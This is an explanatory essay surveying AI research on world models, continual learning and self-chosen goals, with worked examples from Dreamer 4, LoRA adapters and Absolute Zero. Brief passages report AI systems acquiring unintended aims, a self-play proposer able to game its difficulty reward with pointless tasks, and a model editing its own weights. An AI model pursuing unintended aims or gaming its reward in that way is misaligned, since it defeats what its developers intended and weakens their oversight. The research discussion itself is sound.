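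In 1,000 test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, one of Google's models for language and images, learned only by imitating the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An earlier OpenAI agent with a hundred times as much data rarely got beyond making sticks. Practice in imagination helped most with the later, harder steps.

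蒋 writes that Dreamer 4 worked out how to mine diamonds without any demonstrations, but all of its training data came from people's games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the previous version, Dreamer 3, found diamonds without human data by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps. A robot can't practise like that without breaking things, so Hafner and colleagues took on the harder problem of learning without playing the real game. People also gave Dreamer 4 a list of intermediate tasks to follow during the test, so it didn't have to discover that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

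The researchers tested Dreamer 4's world model separately by letting a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4's model takes only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed into other items. An agent that practises in an inaccurate world model can learn behaviour that works only in that model.

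In another experiment, the researchers trained a version of the model on video of Minecraft's ordinary landscape and its two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which look quite different. The training data included the players' key presses only for the ordinary landscape. The model still predicted the effects of actions in the other two, with 76–80% of the improvement in accuracy that came from having key presses for all three. So it could transfer what it had learned about actions to places where it had only video. This is easier than moving from a game to a kitchen, because Minecraft's controls work the same way everywhere.

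Dreamer 4 learns to compress frames by reconstructing their pixels, which LeCun considers wasteful. But it predicts the future in compressed form, as Hafner pointed out in reply. They therefore disagree only about whether an encoding should contain enough information to redraw the scene.

### A taxi driver with a doubtful map

If a network that only predicts the next token can learn a world model, researchers may not need to build one deliberately. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether such networks learn one, using the streets of Manhattan. They turned routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides into lists of directions and trained small language models on them from scratch, without a map. Given a starting intersection and a destination, a model had to produce the turns.

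The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, which suggested that it had learned the city's layout, but its routes often failed after a detour. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its chosen turns with other legal ones, only 69% of its routes remained valid, and at 10% only 8% did. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns. At that length, a 1% chance per turn puts at least one detour into about a third of routes, which is close to the 31% that failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

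Another model, trained on routes that wandered at random, did much better, and 97% of its routes were valid even with half its turns replaced at random. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, but for half of the places tested, the model accepted continuations after one route that it rejected after the other. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its answers, some streets pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

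Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside this second model. They could identify nearly every intersection from its activations. When they edited the activations to move the taxi next to its destination, the model usually finished the journey from there. They also found a representation of the direction of the goal. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant places.

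The model made impossible turns because it lost its position on the map. It represents each intersection as a direction, and the directions for over 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions. An intersection and its nearest neighbour are on average 48 degrees apart, so a signal of 5 units for one also registers as more than 3 units for the other. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could become stronger. Strengthening the right signal largely restored the model's performance. Confusing two intersections often doesn't cause an error, because the model gives similar directions to intersections with the same legal turns.

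So Vafa's group was wrong about why this model failed, although the model still gets lost when it loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers the model trained on random routes, so it doesn't show that the one trained on shortest routes also has an accurate map. The contrast between the two models suggests that the training data matter a great deal. Training only on efficient routes does little to teach a network what lies on either side of them.

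Network design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the taxi task with a network that also learns to predict its own next internal state, an idea close to JEPA. Adding layers helped substantially, but widening them hardly helped. The tests exclude routes that require longer planning than the training did, so a failure more likely indicates that the network's map is bad.

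### Why a general agent must have a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at enough long tasks must have a world model, however it was trained. They define competence by two numbers. The depth n is the greatest number of subgoals a task can require in sequence. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate can fall below the best possible agent's. If the best agent would succeed at a task 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

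The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticking door opens on 70% of attempts. In a simplified version of the method, the agent chooses one of two goals for its next ten attempts, either that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal, which is "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. This switch shows that the agent treats the door's probability of opening as about 0.7. Someone who offered the agent enough such choices could reconstruct the probability of every outcome of every action.

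If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.075 when n = 101. Agents that can handle longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a world model.

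The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the rules never change and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Most of these assumptions fail in a kitchen. For example, an agent that breaks a cup can't return to the state in which the cup was whole. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden information and randomness, and to less general agents.

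This supports half of LeCun's position. If his opponents build an agent that is good at many kinds of long tasks, it will contain a world model. But the theorem gives no reason to think that developers must design the world model separately instead of getting one by training on text and practice. It also shows only that an observer could work out a world model from the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not consult one before it acts.

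### Robots and driverless cars

Some researchers think language was already enough for generality. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He reasons, much as Sutskever does, that a model that predicts words well has an open-ended range of abilities. LeCun usually answers such claims by asking where the robots are. He says a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and no machine can.

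Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020, and by 2025 it was doing so in several American cities. These cars must predict what other drivers and pedestrians will do, including how they will respond to the car's own movements, so they have a working world model of traffic. But they also depend on detailed maps, expensive sensors and many millions of miles of experience, and Waymo prepares for each new city. A teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours, though only after 17 years of practice at seeing and moving. METR's estimate that progress in self-driving is several times slower than in programming fits LeCun's view that physical skill is the harder problem.

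Language models have started to control robots as well. Claude Fable 5.2's results on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks are evidence that such models have learned something useful about the effects of actions. But RoboDojo is a simulation, so it leaves out some of the ways real objects change, such as getting greasy. Anthropic has not published enough about the training to show how much of the skill came from text, pictures or practice on similar tasks.

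Robots may also be progressing slowly because physical work lacks the conditions that favoured Go and mathematics, rather than because a capability is missing. There is no internet-sized collection of recorded hand movements, physical trials can't be sped up, and someone has to reset the objects after each one. Robot hands also have a much poorer sense of touch than people's. If so, a world model would help mainly by making large amounts of practice possible, as the simulated console did for Atari. Hafner expects it to work for household robots, and told 蒋's source that what remains is mostly data, computing power and large-scale deployment.

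Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that enlarging today's world models will be enough. People also reason about causes and about what others are thinking, and they switch between models to suit the task. He told New Scientist, in an interview quoted by MIT News, that it is a misconception "that there is a single world model in the brain". A person carrying a full tray through a crowded room needs to predict both how the glasses will slide and whether a man facing away is about to step back. Dreamer 4 and the JEPA systems have made progress on physical predictions like the first.

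## Continual learning: keeping new knowledge after training

Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended. A robot that pushes a cup off a wet table, for example, needs it in order to push more gently next time. People learn this way all their lives. Of the capabilities proposed as missing, current systems most plainly lack this one. A language model can pick up a client's preferences over an afternoon and retain none of them in the next session, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

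### Why models stop learning

Companies have practical reasons for keeping a model's weights fixed after its release. Millions of people share the same weights, so a model that learned from all of them could pick up abusive behavior from a few determined users or repeat one client's secrets to another. Testing would also become harder. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports a warning by the computer scientist Yejin Choi that safety tests from before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be a way to keep AI safe.

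The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a problem older than language models in which a network can lose what it learned before when it trains on something new. Researchers have had little theory of when and why this happens. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) offers one for deep, wide networks.

### Forgetting in a network with two weights

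The effect appears even in a network with two inputs and two weights, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose both weights start at 0, and the right answer for the input (1, 1) is 2. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them equally until each is 1.

Now the network has to learn to output 0 for the input (1, 0), which currently gives 1. Because the second input is 0, the second weight has no effect on this error and training leaves it unchanged. Training lowers the first weight to 0, which makes the weights (0, 1). This corrects the new answer but lowers the network's answer for (1, 1) from 2 to 1. The weights (0, 2) would give both answers correctly, but training didn't reach them because the new example contained no information about the old one.

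The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples with new ones. If the network above trains on its first example again, both weights rise by 0.5, to (0.5, 1.5). Training on the second example then changes them to (0, 1.5), and the answer for (1, 1) is now 1.5. Two more rounds on both examples raise that answer to 1.75 and then 1.875, as the weights approach (0, 2). But replay requires the developer to keep the old examples, and the amount to replay grows as the network learns more.

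Larger networks may forget less. If the network had a third weight, and the new task used only the third input, training on that task would not change the first two weights. A wide network has more room for this kind of separation. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that language models go through several stages of training on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, so the effect of size is not settled. Lampinen's argument is also stronger for training that developers supervise, since they can mix in old data and discard a run that goes wrong. A model that learned on its own from its users' activity would have neither safeguard.

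Even a network that forgets nothing can gradually become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Lampinen thinks ordinary training techniques reduce this problem too. In his view, language models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier to learn. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one quickly and may understand the earlier ones better as a result.

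### Notes and longer contexts

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the model's weights unchanged and store new knowledge as text. The software around the model saves notes, finds the ones that seem relevant and puts them into the context window. Most chat products now do some version of this. Keeping a record can help a lot, as it did when GPT-6 Astra kept its reasoning between moves in ARC-AGI-3.

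A model also has to ignore irrelevant notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, keeps bringing up one that Claude ignores. Newer models handle notes better, and the essay predicts that notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, is more doubtful. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes working out a software improvement with Claude Code, a programming agent. The agent then summarized the session without recording the reason for the improvement, and later undid the change. Patel also thinks that many skills can't be put into words. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. He thinks no instructions would be good enough. The comparison is a little unfair to language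 models, which are seldom complete beginners. An experienced saxophonist could do a lot with a page of notes on how a particular band plays a piece. The comparison applies best to jobs unlike anything in a model's training.

A longer context window would make summaries less necessary. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning, and that the only obstacles to longer contexts were engineering problems. Patel objected that people report worse answers when the context is very long. Amodei replied that this can happen when a developer trains a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

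A long window requires a lot of memory, however, because a model stores intermediate results for every token in it. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) found that a text of 128,000 tokens took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory in a model with only about two billion weights. At that rate, 10 million tokens would take more than 900 gigabytes for a single user. Developers can compress these results, but a window that holds years of work would still be expensive.

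### Training the weights again

The alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on new data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this much cheaper. Suppose the weights of one layer form a grid W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B with 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The layer then uses

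W′ = W + BA.

The product BA is the same size as W, so it can alter any of the million weights, but training sets only 16,000 numbers. A and B together are called an adapter, and removing it restores the original model.

In *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 60.0% correct on eight tasks without a LoRA adapter and 75.8% with one trained for each task. A single adapter trained on 479 tasks reached 71.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on specialising in one task. The page is mainly about Text-to-LoRA, a network that generates an adapter from a plain-language description of a task. Its adapters reached 73.9%.

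Conventional fine-tuning needs somebody to choose the task, collect the data and run the training. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a job for which this is impractical. A biologist told Patel that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a network to do that. Patel agrees, but points out that the network would have to learn how her laboratory prepares its slides, and that her job contains many other small tasks of the same kind. Building a training process for each would not be worthwhile. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

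### Turning a document into an adapter

Doc-to-LoRA, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automates part of this process. It builds on context distillation, which uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives a document and a question, while the student copy receives only the question. Training adjusts the student's adapter until the student gives each possible next word about the same probability as the teacher. The student can then answer questions about the document without it being in the context window.

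Distillation is slow because the system has to write many questions about each document and train on the answers. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on a very large number of documents to produce the adapter directly. This network reads a new document once and outputs an adapter in less than a second.

In their first experiment, they hid a four-digit number in filler text. The language model could take in only 8,000 tokens, and the adapter-producing network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. They cut longer texts into pieces of up to 1,024 tokens and joined the pieces' adapters. The model then had to give the number without seeing the text. It was almost always right for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times its input limit, and needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory.

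A second experiment used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. With only the adapter, the model achieved 82.5% of its score with the passage in its context window. On a sample of 100 questions, this ratio was 87%, and producing an adapter took about a tenth of a second. Ordinary distillation with 100 invented questions per passage reached 65% and took more than ten minutes.

These results show that a network can move facts from a text into weights very quickly, though it loses some of them. Most of the tests measure recall, however, not whether the model gets better at a job. Joined adapters also grow with each piece of text, and accuracy began to fall after about 40 pieces, while months of experience would fill many thousands. Charakorn and colleagues suggest another possible weakness, that the adapters may work partly by treating every later question as if it were about the document.

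*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reported a method that has no training step. Researchers let a downloadable model with 27 billion weights access those weights, see its graded answers and run itself. The model found a cause of its mistakes and edited the weights responsible, which raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models from one family made no edit or damaged themselves, so the skill seems to depend on size. But continual learning would require thousands of such edits, and each could undo earlier ones, as the second example did in the two-weight network.

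### Sutton and Javed's different design

Adapters and notes add to a model that was designed to stop learning after training. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that design is the mistake. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience as long as they run, and that set some of their own subproblems.

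Sutton and Javed base their case for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep correcting its approximation. A delivery robot, for example, could never store every street in the world in full detail, but it could know the streets on this month's route well and learn new ones when the route changed. If they are right, no amount of training before release would be enough.

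Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network should change. The continual version also tracks how much each unit contributes, and regularly gives a small fraction of the least useful units new random weights. Those units can then learn something new, as they could at the start of training.

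Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and others tested continual backpropagation on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two categories apart, then moved on to another pair. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same accuracy as a network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline.

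But each score measured only the current task, so the experiment is evidence that the method cures loss of plasticity, not that it cures forgetting. A unit that matters only for an old task contributes little to the current one, so the method might reset it and make forgetting worse. Sutton may have a further idea for protecting such units, but this experiment doesn't support a claim as strong as his.

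Google has tried designs in which parts of a network learn at different speeds. Transformer describes Titans, which adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when something unexpected happens, while the main network stays fixed. The later HOPE system has fast layers that change at once and slow layers that preserve older knowledge. HOPE did better than standard networks on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Google also did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic conditions, and Liu thought HOPE was probably just forgetting "a little bit less".

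### Can a model with fixed weights imitate a learner?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model with fixed weights can't use its context window to do the kind of learning that takes people months or years. If a fixed model could learn enough that way, this work on weights would be unnecessary.

Byrnes starts with a program, the player, that learns Breakout by reinforcement learning. Its weights are random at first, and it improves over a million moves as training changes them. Suppose a developer trains a second network, the imitator, to predict the player's moves throughout this process, then freezes the imitator's weights and lets it play. The imitator might play as well as the player did at any stage it saw. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies the player had not yet found.

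The player would learn by changing its weights. The imitator can't change its own, so it would have to represent the player's weights in its activations, the temporary numbers its layers produce, and calculate the player's updates there for millions of steps. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could discover how to do that, but Byrnes thinks no practical network will. Similarly, a language model could imitate somebody who has never studied category theory, or somebody who has studied it for a month, but could not go through the month of learning.

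Byrnes accepts that a context window can stand in for a small number of weight updates. He doesn't conclude that language models can never become superintelligent, and he expects someone will eventually invent a good method for updating weights. He doesn't think Doc-to-LoRA is that method, because by continual learning he means building new understanding, not only storing information.

Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers), from a model's training text, along with everything that depends on it. The developer then puts several textbooks on the subject into the context window and asks questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the concepts build on each other. To understand an eigenvector, for example, a reader needs to know what a matrix is and how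 to multiply by one. Information passes in one direction through a network's fixed number of layers, so the model would have to build up all these concepts in a single pass to produce one token, then start again for the next. A student doesn't have to work out the early chapters again when she reads later ones, because her brain changes as she reads.

The main reply is that written reasoning removes the limit on depth. Each token the last layer produces becomes an input to the first layer on the next pass, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million sequential steps. It could write its own explanation of a matrix, then use that to work out matrix multiplication, and so on up to eigenvectors.

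Byrnes answers that such an explanation is only more text, like the textbooks the model failed to understand, and that the same weights still have to process it. Each token also carries little information, since choosing one out of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a layer's activations consist of thousands of numbers. On the other hand, reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that its early layers can use easily. The model also keeps its stored results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't start from nothing on each pass.

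The reply seems right that a fixed number of layers is no absolute barrier, but a method that works in principle could still need far too many tokens to be practical. The successes of 2026 don't settle whether this is the case. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in context, but those games have few concepts that build on each other. The Riemann proof uses many such concepts, but Claude had learned most of the necessary number theory during training.

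Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would be difficult because so much of science uses linear algebra. Researchers could use a smaller field, such as knot theory. They would train a model on data that excludes the field, give one copy the textbooks in its context window, fine-tune another copy on the same books, and let both reason without a length limit. If the fine-tuned copy's lead grew on exercises from later chapters, that would support Byrnes. If long reasoning closed the gap instead, changing the weights would matter less than he thinks.

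### The prediction for 2026

Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and nothing he told them improved their work. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what he and his audience liked. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person does.

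Ilya Sutskever considers continual learning just as important. The Decoder quotes him saying "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He pictures a future superintelligence as a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who learns each job by doing it.

Anthropic's leaders have been more optimistic. In August 2025 Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". In the February 2026 interview, he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and thought AI might have most of its effects without continual learning. In programming, he said, an agent can read all of a company's code into its context and understand within minutes what might take a new engineer six months. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of most of what the engineer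 has to learn. Patel's argument is stronger, since few video editors have a written record of what they know about their employer's taste.

Sholto Douglas made the boldest prediction, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December of that year, companies had improved their models' notes, summaries and context windows, but no leading AI company appeared to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its weights as people use it. Companies may have more advanced systems that they haven't released, but a model that could learn a job the way Patel's editors did would be valuable, so a company that had one would have good reason to sell it. People could also disagree about what counts as "satisfying". In December 2025, Patel forecast that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human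 level might take another five to ten years. The evidence so far fits his forecast better than Douglas's.

### How much would lasting memory add?

Models might not need to learn as people do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the problem to flight, which engineers achieved with powerful engines and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. Similarly, good notes and retrieval and a very long context window might be enough for any practical purpose. Lampinen also doubts that every goal requires continual learning, since language models seem to have reached new mathematical insights even though they may learn a new area less efficiently than a mathematician does.

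A result from *LoRA Adapters On Tap* gives a rough idea of how much written instructions and weight changes can each help. On a wider set of tasks, a small model with a plain prompt got 55.8% right. Adding a description of the task raised this to 60.6%, while an adapter trained on many tasks raised it to 66.3%. Changing the weights helped about twice as much as the description did. But the adapter had many solved examples to learn from, and current models follow written instructions much better than this one did, so notes probably close more of the gap today.

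The balance between keeping notes and updating weights must also depend on the job. A legal assistant who has to remember a client's deadline needs only a note. A biologist who recognises a macrophage on her laboratory's slides would find it hard to write down what she sees, so a model doing her job would probably need new weights, or at least many example pictures in its context.

Ordinary benchmarks can't measure this, because they treat each task as the model's first. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, complains that researchers talk about how smart agents are but not about how much they learn. A better test would give an agent a hundred jobs for the same client, in order, and compare the quality of its early and late work. One copy would start each job afresh, a second would keep notes, and a third would keep notes and also update its weights. If the second and third improved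 equally, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would be a much smaller gap in its general ability than it seemed. If the second stopped improving after ten jobs while the third kept getting better, Patel would be right about what is missing.

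## Goal formation: systems that choose their own tasks

A model that kept updating its weights would still need people to choose its tasks unless it could choose them itself. "Goal formation" can mean several things. An agent asked to book a trip might set itself the subgoal of finding out when the client is free. A system might invent exercises to practise on, or choose a question that nobody has asked before, as a scientist does. Training can also leave a system with an aim that its developers never intended.

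Current systems set subgoals, and they can invent useful exercises when a program checks the answers. There is much less evidence that they can choose questions worth answering. Unintended aims have also started to appear.

### Subproblems from an agent's own experience

Rich Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "having a goal is a central part of the mind", and he thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. In reinforcement learning (RL), someone other than the system decides what earns reward, and that reward can be too rare to learn from. A robot rewarded only when it delivers a parcel gets no feedback during the hour it spends navigating doors, lifts and corridors.

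Sutton wants the agent to fill this gap by setting itself subproblems. It starts from features, things it has learned to detect in its experience, such as being inside a lift. For each promising feature, it sets itself the problem of making that feature occur. Solving the problem gives it an option, which is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. The agent then learns to predict where each option leads, so it can plan a delivery as "reach the lift, then the corridor" instead of as thousands of wheel movements. It keeps the features that prove useful in planning and builds new ones from them, which provide further subproblems. Dreamer 4, by contrast, followed a list of intermediate tasks that people had written.

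A subproblem can conflict with the main goal, however. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this by scoring each attempt at a subproblem as

reward collected on the way + estimated value of the final situation + bonus for the feature.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per minute and gets a bonus of 10 points for reaching the lift. A short cut through a flower bed takes 3 minutes but does 20 points of damage, while the path takes 6 minutes. Both routes end at the same lift, so the value of the final situation doesn't affect the choice. The short cut scores −3 − 20 + 10 = −13 and the path scores −6 + 10 = 4, so the robot learns to use the path. If the subproblem had been only to reach the lift quickly, the robot would have learned to drive over the flowers. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the method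 in small grid worlds, so their results don't show how well an agent could pick useful features in a real building.

Language models learn to set subgoals differently, from the many plans in their training data. GPT-6 Astra must have chosen many subgoals to win the ARC-AGI-3 games, and programming agents routinely divide a job into steps. The missing capability is therefore unlikely to be setting subgoals. Sutton's approach would add lasting skills, because his agent keeps each option, whereas a language model's plan usually disappears when the session ends.

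### Inventing tasks to practise on

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described in 2023, was an early language-model agent that chose its own tasks. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing short programs. GPT-4 proposed each new task based on the agent's possessions and surroundings and a general instruction to discover as many different things as possible. For example, it might propose mining stone after the agent made a wooden pickaxe. Voyager saved the programs that worked and reused them in harder tasks, but GPT-4's weights never changed. Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier agents. When the researchers chose tasks at random instead, the number of items fell by 93%, which shows that the order of tasks mattered. However, GPT-4's training data included a lot about Minecraft, so some of its good choices probably came from human players.

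In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model's weights on tasks the model invented. The same model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver, and RL improves it at both. All the tasks concern short Python programs. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The proposer writes the program and the input, and a computer runs the program to get the output.

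The solver might have to predict the output, or it might get the program and the output and have to find an input. Different inputs can give the same output (the list [6] also gives 12), so the checker runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing it with the original input. In a third type of task, the solver gets several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program. The checker tests this program on further inputs, so one that only lists the known answers will fail.

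The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

A task that the solver gets right 25% of the time earns the proposer 0.75, and one it gets right 75% of the time earns 0.25. As the solver improves, a familiar kind of task earns less, so the proposer has to find harder ones. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task the solver ever gets right, even by luck, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. If the solver makes eight attempts, for example, one success earns the proposer 0.875, while four successes earn 0.5.

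The process started with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The trained models then took standard tests of coding and mathematics written by people. The table gives average scores before and after training for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Coder and for Meta's Llama 3.1. The number in each name is the number of weights in billions.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
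|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7B model gained about 10 points overall. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on problems collected by people. Among the three Qwen models, gains increased with model size.

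All the practice was on programs, yet the largest gains were in mathematics. This looks like strong transfer, but self-invented practice may have mostly brought out mathematical ability that the model had already acquired from text. The Coder model gained 15.2 points, which put it only about two points above a version of Qwen that scored 37.0 after ordinary instruction training. Zhao and colleagues point out that models trained on human-written coding problems improved at mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points. That comparison overstates their method's advantage, because four of those six models started from the version that scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, which is still much less than 15.2.

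Sutton and Javed object to synthetic data, which they call "a big mistake", for the same reason they object to simulators. This criticism applies only partly to Absolute Zero, because a computer actually runs the programs, so the answers are correct. But a system can't learn what a client wants or how a wet cup slides by practicing on Python programs.

People also made the most important choices. They had the model practise on programs, chose the types of task it could propose and defined what counted as a good one. The reward measures difficulty, but a difficult task can be pointless. A proposer could get a high reward by asking for the input to a long, arbitrary calculation that nobody would want to reverse.

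### Could a system invent Go?

In an interview in January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that AI clearly could not yet invent scientific hypotheses, as opposed to proving existing ones. He said AI could play Go as well as a world champion, but asked, "could a system invent Go?" He also asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi passed something like the Go test, if the test is taken literally. It combined parts of the rules of existing board games, played the new games against itself and scored them on qualities such as how uncertain the winner remained. It invented Yavalath, in which a line of four wins but a line of three loses, and a publisher later sold the game. But Browne had supplied both the rules to combine and the measures of a good game. Hassabis presumably wants a system that can tell whether a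 game is worth playing without being given those measures.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define this kind of creativity. They call a system open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer. They are novel if the observer's current understanding gets worse at predicting them over time, and learnable if studying more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. A clock isn't open-ended because it never produces anything novel, and neither is a stream of random digits, because studying the earlier digits doesn't help predict the later ones. The history of science meets both conditions, since a chemist in 1800 could not have predicted today's chemistry but could have learned it step by step.

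Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI more capable than people must be open-ended, because it has to produce knowledge that is new to us, and that a model trained once on a fixed dataset will not be open-ended. They think language models could become open-ended if developers combined them with methods for generating and selecting new tasks. Their definition requires a system's output to be new and learnable but not important, so a system could meet it by producing an endless series of theorems that no mathematician cared about.

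The mathematical results of 2026 don't show whether AI can choose good questions, because people had posed the famous questions it answered. OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, but Erdős had noticed in 1946 that the problem was interesting. Claude proposed the most surprising step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and finding a step like that requires some sense of what is worth trying. But mathematicians can judge such a step by whether it helps to prove the theorem, and they have no comparable test for a new question.

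Researchers could adapt Hassabis's question about Einstein to measure how well a model chooses questions. They would train a model only on texts from before a certain year, ask it to list the most promising questions in a field, and count how many later led to important work. Experts could also rank the model's questions alongside ones that scientists posed at the time, without knowing which were the model's. Counting later work would undervalue good questions that nobody pursued, but the test would still measure the choice of questions separately from the ability to answer them.

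ARC Prize may attempt something similar with its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation, though ARC Prize had published nothing official about it when they wrote. The designers will need a way to score innovation. If they reward closeness to an answer chosen in advance, they will be measuring goal inference again, as in ARC-AGI-3. If they use human judges, results will take longer and be easier to dispute.

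### Can people supply the goals?

Perhaps a general system doesn't need to choose its own questions. Accountants mostly work on problems that clients bring, and people still consider them intelligent. A person can tell a system what to aim for in a few seconds. If most paid work came with instructions, a system that could do any task on request would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't test whether a system can choose its own goals either.

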